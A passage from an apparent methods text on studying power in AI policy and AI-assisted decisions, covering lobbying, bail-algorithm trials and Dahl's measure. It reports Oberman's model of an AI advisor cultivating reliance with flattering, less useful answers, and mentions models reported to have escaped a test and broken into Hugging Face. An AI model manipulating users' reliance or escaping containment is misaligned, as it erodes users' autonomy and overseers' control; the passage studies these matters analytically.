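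The table is too short to prove much about American AI policy as a whole. At least three of the six rows concern the same question, whether the federal government should override state laws, so the rows are not six independent tests. The date a study ends also matters, as it did with the Atlanta mayor's promise of new housing. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that some Republicans were promoting pre-emption again within five months of the Senate vote. The executive order followed in December.

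Recording each side's first position helps researchers avoid the common error of mistaking a concession for agreement. Suppose a company opposes a bill because it requires outside audits, the sponsor drops the audits, and the company then endorses the bill. A researcher who starts with the endorsement instead of the first draft will count the company and the sponsor as allies who both won, and miss that the company defeated the sponsor on audits. The researcher should score each important clause separately, because the sponsor may still have won on the others.

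The FRONTIER Act could produce the opposite error. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described an early version that would have overridden state laws for three years. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported the head of CCIA as saying that pre-emption was not an objective "for its own sake" and that the industry wanted a consistent national approach. If CCIA eventually accepts a law that lets stronger state rules stand, it will appear among the winners, even though such a law would be a considerable retreat from the ten-year pause that large technology companies wanted in 2025.

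Researchers would need the same history to score California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on developers of advanced AI, and the Omnibus with which the European Union amended its AI Act in 2026. Birhane and colleagues cite reports that the European Commission uncritically adopted the industry's call to "simplify" the Act. To test this, a researcher would compare the companies' earliest requests with the Commission's proposal and the final text, then ask whether European governments had wanted the same changes for their own reasons. Companies may ask for different things in private than in public, and the records of those private conversations may stay closed for years.

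The White House Accord of September 2026 is a voluntary agreement between Trump and leading AI companies. Everyone who signed it accepted its terms, so the signing alone can't show whose wishes prevailed. A researcher would need earlier drafts or accounts of the negotiations to find out what either side gave up.

### What money bought

Spending records show how hard a group tried to win. Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) put AI lobbying at a record $130 million in 2025, when the industry's top priority lost by 99 votes to 1. Some of that money may have helped the industry on less visible matters that a table of major decisions would miss, such as the wording of particular clauses.

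Campaign money is easier to compare with results. Two networks of super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections, took opposite sides on AI regulation in 2026. According to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, Leading the Future, which favours light regulation, had $125 million from donors including Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First Action, which supports stricter rules, had raised $80 million, half of it from the AI company Anthropic.

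Their results show why a simple success rate is a poor measure of power. NDTV Profit reports that 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future won (85 per cent), with two races still undecided, compared with ten of the 17 backed by Public First (59 per cent). But Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats, who would probably have won without it.

A contest in which the two networks backed different sides is more informative. Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him, Public First spent $15 million supporting him, and he lost. Leading the Future got the result it wanted despite spending less, although many other factors affect the result of a single primary. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's law, won his election with Public First's help.

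A winning candidate may also disappoint the donors. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and endorsed state AI regulations that the group's funders opposed. The group also supported Obernolte, as Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* reported. He co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, but he may have agreed with the group before it spent anything on him. To show that the money had an effect, a researcher would have to find a position that a politician changed after the group's spending, or a vote that the group's candidates decided.

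These coalitions can also split. After the Bores race, Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future when OpenAI employees objected. Another major donor, Ron Conway, distanced himself from the group in October. Anthropic is funding the other side, so it makes little sense to score "the AI industry" as one participant. A careful table would list each company separately, and might have to list a company's employees apart from its executives.

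### Whether the same people keep winning

The record so far fits the pluralist reading better than the elitist one, because no one group regularly got its way. Large technology companies lost in the Senate and in Connecticut. The administration and companies close to it did better when the president could act alone, as with the executive order and the chip sales. Colorado's new law also moved closer to what they wanted, though nobody has shown that the lawsuits caused the change.

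Voters also constrained the companies. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) reports that Musk spent about $224 million to support Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races. This is roughly what pluralists would expect of elections, but national feeling against Republicans may explain much of the result.

The elitist reading is still partly persuasive because so few people could afford to take part. Both campaign networks relied largely on money from the technology industry, and even the campaign for stricter rules depended partly on an AI company. The disagreement between Anthropic and its rivals is real, but neither side necessarily wants what a benefit claimant or a job applicant would want from AI policy.

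A list of decisions also tends to leave out successful obstruction. As NDTV Profit observes, stopping or diluting a bill in Congress is much easier than passing one. Without a federal law, companies that oppose national safety rules have what they want, but companies that want to override state laws do not. A company may belong to both groups, so a researcher needs to find out what it wants on each issue before deciding whether inaction was a victory for it.

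### How slowing AI down reached the agenda

None of the decisions in the table was about how fast companies should develop AI, although an open letter had asked laboratories in March 2023 to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. A researcher who chose issues from the official record of early 2026 could easily have concluded that nobody was arguing about the pace of development.

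Most official proposals before July 2026 did not aim to slow AI development. The White House's March legislative framework sought a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and the June House draft combined rules for advanced AI with limits on state laws. For earlier years, a researcher could read the transcripts of the six Senate hearings on "Oversight of AI" in 2023 and 2024 to see who raised the idea of slowing down and how senators answered. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) drew on Lukes to code the same transcripts for ways of talking about AI that reflected the industry's view of the public interest.

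The issue became much harder for officials to ignore on 28 July, when *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported on "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, but did not ask for an immediate halt. *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal 'real AI risk'* (Financial Express) soon reported 1,293 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

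A positional study might have missed some of these people. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) identified an "AI executive elite" by the posts its members held and deliberately left out chief scientists and academics. That was reasonable for a study of people with direct control over money and development, but some of the people it excluded helped raise this issue.

The letter also attributed the earlier silence to competitive pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. If that is right, no one had to suppress the proposal, because any company that acted on it would have fallen behind. When a proposal is missing from the agenda, an investigator shouldn't infer from that alone that someone kept it off.

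In September the heads of the laboratories took up the subject themselves. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* reports that Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, left the industry on 8 September and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Four days later Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Altman and Musk agreed within hours.

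National politicians now had to respond, and most of those in charge refused to regulate. Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, warned that emergency regulation would make the United States lose the race with China. Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'* quotes him as saying that Congress was "obviously less qualified" to write the rules than the people developing AI. Several of those people had just asked for help in slowing down, but Johnson evidently did not defer to them on that.

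Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, called for action to "slow down the pace of development", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Washington scrambles to meet calls for AI guardrails*. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a pause in the development of advanced systems. Ten House members of both parties were more cautious, asking in a letter for legislation on oversight, security and transparency, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. Johnson cancelled the last day of votes, and the House left for its election recess a day early.

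After Democrats won both chambers in November, Trahan's new version of the FRONTIER Act included disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models. Lau and colleagues also report that House members formed a cross-party caucus on AI safety and innovation. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* called for a special committee on automated AI research, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a select panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) mentions William Lawrence, an incoming House member who had campaigned for a pause.

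By early December, politicians were openly discussing the speed of AI development, but the leading House bill would require companies to report on it and submit to audits, not to slow down. The laboratory employees and executives had more success in raising the issue than in getting what they asked for. Their influence is hard to separate from that of other events. OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code, and many voters were worried about AI as an election approached. To judge how much the insiders mattered, a researcher could ask congressional staff when they began working on the subject and what prompted them, then check their answers against dated drafts and emails.

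## How to measure an AI system's power over decisions

An investigator can measure how much an AI system influences the staff of a hospital or a benefits office by comparing what they decide when they see its recommendations with what they decide when they do not. A list of who won public decisions cannot show this influence, because the system may affect thousands of small decisions that no newspaper reports and nobody argues about. Dahl set out the reasoning behind the comparison in 1957, four years before he published his study of New Haven.

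### Dahl's definition of power

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), Dahl started from the intuitive idea that A has power over B to the extent that A can make B do something B would not otherwise do. He imagined standing on a street corner and commanding American drivers to keep to the right. They all do, but he has no power over them, because they would have done so anyway. A police officer who makes drivers turn when most would have gone straight does have power over them.

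Dahl thought that "A has power over B" was too vague to be of much use. A fuller statement would cover four things, which he illustrated with a US president's power over Congress:

- The base is the resources that A can draw on, such as the right to veto bills or to hand out government jobs.
- The means are what A does with those resources, such as threatening a veto.
- The scope is the range of B's responses that A can affect, such as passing or killing a bill.
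- The amount is how far A's action changes the probability of B's response.

He called the amount M and defined it as

M = p1 − p2

where p1 is the probability that B does something when A intervenes, and p2 is the probability that B does it when A does not. For example, suppose that a student called Jones has a 1 per cent chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl threatens to fail him unless he reads it, the chance rises to 99 per cent, so M is 0.98. If Dahl only asks politely and the chance stays at 1 per cent, M is 0. The same person can therefore have a great deal of power by one means and none by another.

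M can also be negative. Dahl gave the example of a son who goes swimming whenever his father asks him to mow the lawn, but would otherwise have stayed at home. Similarly, staff could distrust an AI system so much that they tended to do the opposite of what it recommended. The measure does not depend on what A intended, so an investigator can use it without deciding whether an AI system has intentions.

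### The refusal experiment

In the county housing office, the system's means of power is the recommendation on an officer's screen, and the scope is the officer's decision on a claim. The base might be a rule that officers must consider the recommendation, or their belief that it is usually right. Measuring the amount of power requires an experiment.

Suppose the system recommends refusing 1,000 claims. The office picks 500 of them at random and shows officers the recommendation. For the other 500, it records the recommendation but hides it. Officers refuse 310 claims in the first group and 175 in the second, so p1 is 0.62, p2 is 0.35, and M is 0.27. Because the claims were assigned at random, differences in their strength are unlikely to explain the gap. With groups of this size, the 95 per cent margin of error for M is about 0.06 either way.

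Without the experiment, an office would know only that officers agreed with 62 per cent of the recommendations to refuse. That figure overstates the system's power, because officers would have refused about 175 of those 310 claims without any advice. The recommendations added about 135 refusals, fewer than half of the total.

A related measure is how often officers follow a recommendation when they would otherwise have decided differently. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, call this a decision maker's responsiveness and point out that it can never exceed the agreement rate. The officers would have accepted 325 of the 500 claims without advice but refused 135 of those with it, so their responsiveness is 135/325, or about 42 per cent. This calculation assumes that a recommendation to refuse never made an officer accept a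 claim.

In an extreme case, a system can have high agreement and no power. Suppose the supplier retrains the system every month on the officers' own decisions, until it predicts them very well. Officers now refuse 450 of the 500 claims whether or not they see the recommendation, so agreement is 90 per cent and M is 0.

Dahl met this problem when he and two colleagues ranked 34 US senators by influence, using their recorded votes. A senator who always guessed how the majority would vote, and voted the same way, would have ranked at the top without influencing anyone. Dahl called such a senator a chameleon. He thought that researchers could identify chameleons only by observing what senators did before the vote, and that such evidence would rarely exist. An office that uses an AI system can check for influence more easily, by hiding the system's recommendation and seeing what its officers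 do without it.

The office should repeat the experiment with claims that the system recommends accepting. Officers may follow advice to refuse and ignore advice to accept, or the reverse, and a single average would hide this.

### Experiments in courts

A trial in the bail court of Dane County, Wisconsin, had almost the same design. The judge had to decide whether arrested people must deposit cash before their release or could sign a promise to return. A formula called the Public Safety Assessment scored each person's risk from age and criminal history, and a second formula turned the scores into a recommendation. The assessment is a simple points system, much older in style than today's AI models. Raji and Liu note that only one judge took part. The judge saw the recommendation only in even-numbered cases.

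*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the counts from the trial's interim data. The following table uses them to show how often the judge agreed with each kind of recommendation. The differences are based on unrounded figures.

| Recommendation | Judge agreed without seeing it | Judge agreed after seeing it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
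| Require cash bail | 149 of 344 (43.3%) | 173 of 335 (51.6%) | 8.3 points |
| Release on a signature | 510 of 599 (85.1%) | 543 of 613 (88.6%) | 3.4 points |
| Both kinds | 659 of 943 (69.9%) | 716 of 948 (75.5%) | 5.6 points |

M for a recommendation of cash bail was therefore about 0.08, with a margin of error nearly as large. Seeing the recommendations did not significantly change how accurately the judge identified people who would miss court or commit a new crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that following the formula in every case would have produced worse decisions, mostly by requiring cash bail from too many people who posed no risk.

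Agreement rates are also easy to misread. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, says that judges in the trial who saw the recommendations followed them 70 per cent of the time. In the interim data, 70 per cent is the agreement rate for cases in which the judge had not seen the recommendation and so could not have followed it.

A larger effect appeared in Kentucky, in data from 2011 to 2013. Judges there already had access to a computer's rating of each defendant's risk of misconduct as low, moderate or high. In June 2011 a new policy added a recommendation not to set money bail for people at low or moderate risk, but the risk calculation stayed the same. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compared low- and moderate-risk cases with high-risk cases before and after the change. Lenient decisions for people at low and moderate risk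 rose by 50 per cent.

Part of that rise came about because the policy also required judges to consider the risk levels, which Albright estimates they had previously used in about 80 per cent of cases. After allowing for this, she attributes a rise of 30 to 40 per cent to the recommendations themselves, in cases near the boundary between moderate and high risk. These are relative increases, so they are not values of M. A 40 per cent rise is 4 percentage points if judges had been lenient in 10 per cent of cases, and 20 points if they had been lenient in half.

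Albright also looked at people facing minor charges who had no risk factors. Judges could see without help that these defendants were low-risk, yet lenient decisions for them rose by about 15 percentage points, an M of 0.15, so new information is a poor explanation for the increase. She suggests that the recommendation protected judges from blame, because they could point to the official advice if a released defendant committed a crime. If she is right, the base of the recommendation's power in Kentucky was this protection, and a more accurate prediction would not necessarily have protected judges more.

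In laboratory experiments, researchers sometimes ask people for a judgement, show them the advice, and ask again. *Man and machine* cites one from 2019 in which participants changed their predictions in 7 per cent of cases. This design is cheap and shows what each person thought before seeing the advice. However, people who have just committed to an answer may be unusually reluctant to abandon it, so the design could easily understate the effect of advice given before people form a judgement.

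### Medicine, welfare and office work

Most experiments of this kind have been in medicine. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026), Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that 149 were medical. The medical trials usually measure whether patients do better, which can hide the system's influence on doctors. If an alert leads doctors to treat ten more people, of whom five benefit and five suffer side effects, patients' average health may not change even though the alert had considerable power over the doctors. An investigator interested in power should therefore ask for the trial's data on doctors' decisions as well as patients' outcomes.

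When a welfare officer's decision changes, the claimant usually bears the result. A county can run the refusal experiment on its officers, but it should also follow the claimants to find out how many of the extra refusals were wrong and how many people successfully appealed. It may also have to review accepted claims to learn which ones it should have refused.

AI agents that carry out office tasks are harder to test. Suppose an agent drafts a reply to a tenant, books an inspection and closes the complaint, and a caseworker approves each step. If caseworkers approved 95 per cent of the steps, that would show only how often they agreed with the agent. Hiding the agent's proposal would also change the caseworker's job, because someone would then have to write the reply from scratch. The office could instead give some randomly chosen complaints to caseworkers working without the agent, and have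 someone who does not know which complaints these were compare the outcomes, such as how many tenants got a date for repairs. Wang and Baiocchi limit their methods to systems that give a single recommendation and do not change during the trial, but they think the same concepts apply to generative AI.

### What happens when people override the system

A record of overrides shows that people sometimes resist a system, but not whether they were right to. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2025), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail judges who could depart from an algorithm's recommendation. They found that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most overrides were no better than random. In the working-paper version, they add that the other 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

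*Man and machine* reports that the better judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The worse ones were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which did little to predict misconduct. But the study covered only 62 judges. In the Dane County trial, by contrast, a judge who was free to disagree with the formula did better than it would have alone. The value of an override evidently depends on both the tool and the person using it.

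Overrides can also bring in prejudice. *Man and machine* reports a study of sentencing in which judges who departed from the algorithm's advice tended to give longer sentences to Black defendants. A county that encouraged overrides to reduce the system's power would need to check who benefited from them.

The most useful part of an override record for measuring power is the variation between people. An M of 0.27 could mean that the system had the same moderate influence on all ten of a county's officers. It could also mean an M of 0.80 for two officers and about 0.14 for the other eight, if they all handled equal numbers of claims. In the second case, a claimant's chances would depend heavily on which officer handled the claim.

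### How influence changes with use

Randomly showing and hiding recommendations gives the right answer only if an officer's decision on one claim does not depend on the recommendations that came with earlier claims. Raji and Liu doubt that this condition holds. A judge who sees a score in half of all cases may ignore it to treat everyone consistently. The same judge might rely on the score if it appeared every time, so the trial would underestimate the effect of fully introducing the system. They also model a judge who stops responding after too many high-risk warnings, and one who loses trust after seeing the system make mistakes.

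M can also understate the system's influence. After some months of seeing recommendations, officers may learn which claims the system recommends refusing and refuse similar ones even when the recommendation is hidden. This raises p2, so M falls although the system's influence has grown.

Wang and Baiocchi found that only 51 of their 274 trials dealt with changes of this kind. They recommend measuring four effects, which they define by what happens to the patient or claimant, but the same comparisons work for decisions. Suppose that officers who have never used the housing system refuse 35 per cent of a certain kind of claim. Officers who see a recommendation for the first time refuse 45 per cent, and those who have seen one on every claim for six months refuse 65 per cent. When the office takes the system away from these experienced users, they refuse 50 per cent.

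| Effect | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First use against no use | 45 − 35 = 10 points |
| Habituation | Six months' use against first use | 65 − 45 = 20 points |
| Global | Six months' use against no use | 65 − 35 = 30 points |
| Skilling | Withdrawal after six months against no use | 50 − 35 = 15 points |

The global effect is the sum of the first two effects. A one-day trial would have detected one-third of the global effect. The skilling effect shows that the system changed how officers decide even after they lost access to it, but researchers would have to check the claims to learn whether the officers' judgement got better or worse.

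Wang and Baiocchi would measure all four by randomising the officers rather than the claims. Some officers would always have the system, some would never have it, and others would start or stop using it on different dates. This design needs many officers, which a small county may not have.

An AI system's influence does not necessarily grow over time. *Man and machine* reports that in the sentencing study, algorithmic advice affected judges less as time went on, and it concludes that research on courts gives little sign of over-reliance. It also says that more long-term studies are needed. The tools in those studies gave fixed scores and were not trained to win the judges' approval. Many newer AI systems learn from what users like, and a recent theoretical model examines the possible effects.

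### Oberman's model of growing reliance

In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (August 2026), Oberman asks whether an AI system is safe if it can only give advice. In his model, a person makes a choice in every round and an advisor sends one message. The person does what the message directs with probability ε (epsilon), and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. This probability plays the same part as responsiveness in the refusal experiment, where responsiveness was about 0.42.

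Reliance changes from one round to the next according to a simple rule:

next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here η (eta) is how strongly a message builds reliance, and δ (delta) is how quickly reliance fades. The second term shrinks as ε approaches 1, because less independent behaviour is left to capture. If η is 0.1 and δ is 0, ε goes from 0 to 0.10, then 0.19, then 0.271. If δ is 0.05 instead, ε levels off at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.05), or two-thirds.

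Oberman measures a person's power by their guarantee, which is the best result they can secure whatever the advisor says. For example, a person left alone might always choose a hard task worth 1 over an easy task worth 0. An advisor who always directs them to the easy task will succeed in a share ε of rounds. The person's guarantee is then an average of 1 − ε per round, which is 0.8 when ε is 0.2 and 0.4 when ε is 0.6.

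The guarantee falls even if the advisor is benevolent and always recommends the hard task. The person then loses nothing in practice but could not resist if the advice became harmful. The refusal experiment can miss this vulnerability, because a system that recommends what officers already want has an M of 0 even if they have stopped checking it. If the supplier changed the model, M could suddenly become large. To test whether officers still check the system, an investigator could give them old or invented claims, attach wrong recommendations to some, and count how many of the wrong recommendations they catch.

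Oberman then asks when an advisor would deliberately build reliance. He assumes that users reward the advisor with approval and that those who rely on it more approve of it more. In each round the advisor either gives its most helpful answer or "cultivates" reliance with a flattering, slightly less useful one. In his main example, cultivating immediately lowers approval by 0.1 and raises ε by 0.01 when reliance starts at zero. Each unit of ε adds one unit of approval in every later round. The advisor values each round at 95 per cent of the one before, and a reset at the end of the session erases all reliance.

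Cultivating is worthwhile only if enough rounds remain. If the advisor cultivates in the first round, the later gain is 0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + …), with one term for each remaining round. A 15-round session has 14 such terms, and the gain is 0.097, which is less than the loss of 0.1 from cultivating. A 16-round session has 15 terms and a gain of 0.102. The best strategy is therefore never to cultivate in a 15-round session, but to cultivate in a 16-round one.

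The number 16 is specific to this example. If each cultivating message built reliance ten times as fast, the change would come at three rounds. The model's useful result is that the same advisor with the same goal can behave differently just because the relationship lasts longer, so a short test before launch could miss this completely.

Oberman concludes that checking at launch that users do not rely much on a system gives no lasting assurance, because later messages can change how much they rely on it. He argues that a limit on ε that the advisor cannot alter restricts how much of the guarantee a person can lose, and that frequent resets can remove the motive to cultivate reliance, but that neither repairs harm people have already suffered by following bad advice. He does not explain how a company would enforce a limit on ε, and resets would remove the memory that makes many assistants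 useful.

The model contains no data, and its conclusions rest on several assumptions. The most important is that people either comply with a message or ignore it. But a housing officer who reads that the system recommends refusal because a claimant's income is too high might check the payslips, find that the system has counted a bonus twice, and accept the claim. She has not followed the advice, but it has changed what she did. Oberman leaves out this kind of response. He shows that his formulas can only overstate how much such a person loses, but he has not proved that her guarantee falls steadily as reliance grows.

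He also treats reliance as a single number, although people may trust a system about deadlines and doubt it about eligibility. His model holds fixed the person's goals and their skill at working alone. If skill fades with disuse, a reset would not bring it back, and the model would understate the loss. An investigator could test the model's central claim by measuring responsiveness every month and comparing a system trained on users' approval with one that is not.

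### Willing delegation

Oberman gives the example of a driver who gets good directions from an assistant, stops checking them, and a year later cannot find the route alone. The driver's goals never changed, and nobody forced anything on them. Saying that the assistant has power over the driver may seem as odd as saying that a calculator has power over an accountant.

Dahl's formula contains no term for consent, so an AI system has power over a person who willingly delegates to it if the delegation changes what the person does. This is a reasonable description, and it leaves open whether anyone has been harmed. Delegating can also be sensible. Most of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied would have decided more accurately if they had overridden the algorithm less.

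The most important question is whether people can go back to making the decision themselves. One test, based on the skilling effect, is for the office to withdraw the system for a fortnight and see whether officers still decide competently. An investigator should also find out whether officers have time to check a recommendation, and what happens to those who disagree with it. An officer with five minutes for each claim may say she is happy to rely on the system even though she has no practical alternative.

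The officer can delegate only her own judgement. The claimant whose rent depends on the decision has not agreed to the delegation, and may not know that an AI system was involved.

### Anticipated reactions

People often adjust their behaviour to how they expect others to react. If officers believe that managers will question anyone who accepts a claim against the system's advice, they may start refusing doubtful claims even when the recommendation is hidden, guessing what it probably was to avoid being questioned. Decisions on the two groups of claims then look alike and M is small, although the system and the managers' checks have together changed nearly every decision. An investigator can detect this by including officers or offices that have never had the system, or by suspending the checks for randomly chosen officers and telling them so.

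Elections had a similar effect on bail judges. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their release decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. The judges seem to have feared how voters would react to a mistake. Researchers who studied only the weeks before the election would have attributed some of the voters' influence to the algorithm.

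### Whose power it is

Dahl limited his definition of power to relations among people, which included groups, offices and governments. On that view, a recommendation is a means of exercising power, and the investigator still has to find out who is using it. He warned that a company's president may appear to run it because everyone obeys the policies the president announces, even though the head of sales proposed every one of them beforehand.

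The same formula can help an investigator separate the power of the parties behind an AI system, if it is applied to one party's choice at a time. If the county lowered the score at which the system recommends refusal, the change in officers' decisions would measure the county's power. If the supplier released a new version while the county's settings stayed the same, any change in decisions would measure the supplier's power. Kentucky's policy was much like the first test. The risk calculation did not change, so the effect Albright isolated came from the people who decided what judges should do about each level of risk, not those who designed the score.

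Sometimes the investigator will identify nobody this way. The supplier may be unable to predict what a new version will recommend, and the county may have no setting that changes the recommendations. By Lazar's test, the system itself may then hold the power, because no one effectively controls it. The investigator should still name whoever could switch the system off.

A party's total power also depends on how many people it reaches. Lazar observes that a very small influence on each person can matter a lot across a population. For example, in a county with 1,000 recommended refusals, an M of 0.27 means about 270 changed decisions. A supplier whose model has an M of 0.02 changes about 2,000 decisions across 100,000 such claims nationally. Dahl saw no valid way to combine the size of an effect, the number of people and the range of their decisions into a single score, so an investigator should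 report all three for each party.

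## How to find issues that were kept from decision

The refusal experiment measures power only over claims that reach an officer's desk, so it misses complaints that tenants never file and proposals that councillors never put to the vote. To study those, an investigator has to explain why something did not happen. Bachrach and Baratz proposed a way to do this in the early 1960s and tried it in Baltimore, with disappointing results. Matthew Crenson, another political scientist, did it much better in a study of air pollution.

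### Bachrach and Baratz's order of work

In *Two Faces of Power*, Bachrach and Baratz argued that Hunter's approach and Dahl's both partly settled the answer in advance. They wanted researchers to work in this order:

1. Study the institution's mobilisation of bias, especially its dominant values and accepted procedures.
2. Find out who gains from that bias and who loses.
3. Find out how the people who gain stop others from challenging it.
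4. Study open decisions, as Dahl did.

A researcher who studies open decisions last has a way to tell important ones from routine ones. Dahl chose issues that politicians were already discussing. Lukes explains that, for Bachrach and Baratz, a key issue is one that seriously challenges the people who dominate decisions. By that standard, the eye tests and teacher promotions that Dahl studied in New Haven were probably routine.

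One of Bachrach and Baratz's early examples came from Springdale, a small town that the sociologists Vidich and Bensman had studied. Bachrach and Baratz report that the school administrators there had grievances but prudently said nothing, because rural values dominated the town, few of its leaders were professionals, and by tradition it settled every issue by unanimous vote. The town's records would therefore contain no decision to study, but a researcher could still discover the grievances and observe the tradition that made complaining look hopeless. Bachrach and Baratz concluded that researchers can study how an issue is held back even though they cannot see a nondecision itself.

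Wolfinger (1971), in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, pointed out that fear of other people's reactions could also help challengers in Springdale. When residents gathered enough support for a measure through the Community Club, the village board gave way because it feared they would otherwise put up rival candidates. He also cited a study of Seattle, where most of the business leaders with a reputation for power favoured a proposed law to restrict union membership rules but were afraid to say so publicly, and the proposal failed. An investigator should therefore check whether powerful people, as well as weak ones, are keeping quiet about what they want.

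### Ways of stopping a challenge

In their 1970 book *Power and Poverty*, Bachrach and Baratz redefined a nondecision as a decision that suppresses a challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests. Such a decision can stop a demand before anyone voices it, keep it private, or block it before it reaches the people who could act on it. Officials can also wreck a policy while carrying it out. Atlanta's largely unkept promise of new housing might be an example.

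People who want to stop a challenge can do so in at least five ways:

- Force: they attack or jail the people making the demand, as happened to civil rights campaigners in the American South.
- Threat: they make it costly to raise or pursue the issue. The Indiana Historical Bureau's *The Politics of Pollution in "The Region"* (2018) quotes Carl Weigand, an air-pollution official in the industrial area around Gary, Indiana. He said in 1969 that a company sometimes only had to telephone city hall and mention moving its plant, and officials would not enforce pollution rules.
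- Co-optation: they offer critics a post, a committee or a concession that weakens the demand. Baltimore's leaders set up task forces that took the heat out of the issue of poverty.
- Invoking a rule: they use an existing procedure to block the demand. Bachrach and Baratz gave the example of the US House of Representatives, where the Rules Committee and the seniority system helped long-serving members hold up bills.
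- Changing the rule: they create a new obstacle. For example, a council that dislikes a petition might double the number of signatures it requires.

Most of the Baltimore examples that Lukes and Wolfinger discuss resemble co-optation. The mayor and business leaders responded to Black residents' demands with appointments, task forces and some welfare measures. Black residents eventually gained a place in city politics through open struggle, including riots. Lukes finds this account superficial because it describes individual decisions without explaining how leaders' inaction and the ordinary working of institutions had for so long kept Black residents from even trying to enter politics.

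Wolfinger complained that Bachrach and Baratz counted almost anything as a nondecision. Under their definition, he wrote, a decision-maker seems to make a nondecision every time he wins. Their Baltimore examples included both conservative appointments to city boards and liberal majorities on city task forces. They also included a business association's warm support for racial integration because, they argued, it helped keep middle-class and militant Black residents divided.

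This objection is convincing. If supporting integration and opposing it would both count as suppressing a challenge, no evidence could prove the claim wrong. Bachrach and Baratz could have defended the example by showing that the militants lost followers because of the association's support. They had surveyed Baltimore residents, but Wolfinger found only one clear mention of the results in the book, and no account of how the city's public benefits and burdens were distributed. Bachrach and Baratz therefore largely skipped the second step of their own method.

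### Crenson's two steel cities

In *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), Crenson asked why many American cities had failed to make a political issue of their dirty air. He compared two neighbouring cities in Indiana, East Chicago and Gary. Lukes reports that they were equally polluted and had similar populations, but that East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949 and Gary waited until 1962. East Chicago's action gave Crenson a definite event to look for in Gary, so he did not have to imagine what Gary might have done.

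One company, U.S. Steel, dominated Gary, a city it had built in the early twentieth century. Gary also had a strong party organisation. East Chicago had several steel companies and no strong party organisation when it passed its pollution law.

Crenson attributed much of Gary's delay in regulating air pollution to U.S. Steel's reputation. For a long time nobody raised the issue, because people anticipated the company's reaction. When campaigners did raise it, the company avoided taking a position. One campaigner recalled that its executives would agree that air pollution was terrible and then do nothing either way. He thought an open fight might have achieved something. The issue emerged largely because of the threat of state or federal action. Even then, according to Crenson, U.S. Steel influenced the law's content while seldom intervening directly.

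Gary is a difficult case for the definition of power that Bachrach and Baratz gave in 1963. Under that definition, A has power over B only if A makes clear what it wants and B complies for fear of punishment, but U.S. Steel would not say what it wanted. Bachrach and Baratz also described people who do what they think someone wants, then learn that they misread his wishes or that he never meant to punish them. Gary's politicians may have made the same kind of mistake about U.S. Steel.

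Lukes offers a better test for such cases. He thinks an organisation can exercise power without knowing the effects of its behaviour, if it could have found them out. A drug company exercises power over its customers when it sells a dangerous medicine without checking whether the medicine is safe. Cigarette companies did not exercise this kind of power before anyone suspected that smoking was harmful. U.S. Steel could easily have learned that its silence was holding up action on pollution, since campaigners kept trying to get an answer from it.

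A comparison of two cities cannot show which of their differences mattered. Gary's party organisation might have caused the delay, or residents might have feared for their jobs. Lukes acknowledges assuming that cleaner air would not have meant unemployment. An investigator could test whether such a fear was realistic by checking whether East Chicago lost steel jobs after 1949. If residents kept quiet because they thought U.S. Steel might cut jobs, the company's control over those jobs would still be a source of its power.

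The company may also have been less passive than it looked. Weigand's remark was about a different company and came after Gary had passed its law. But it shows why a lack of public statements is weak evidence of inaction, since a telephone call to a councillor may leave no record.

### Fifty-one cities

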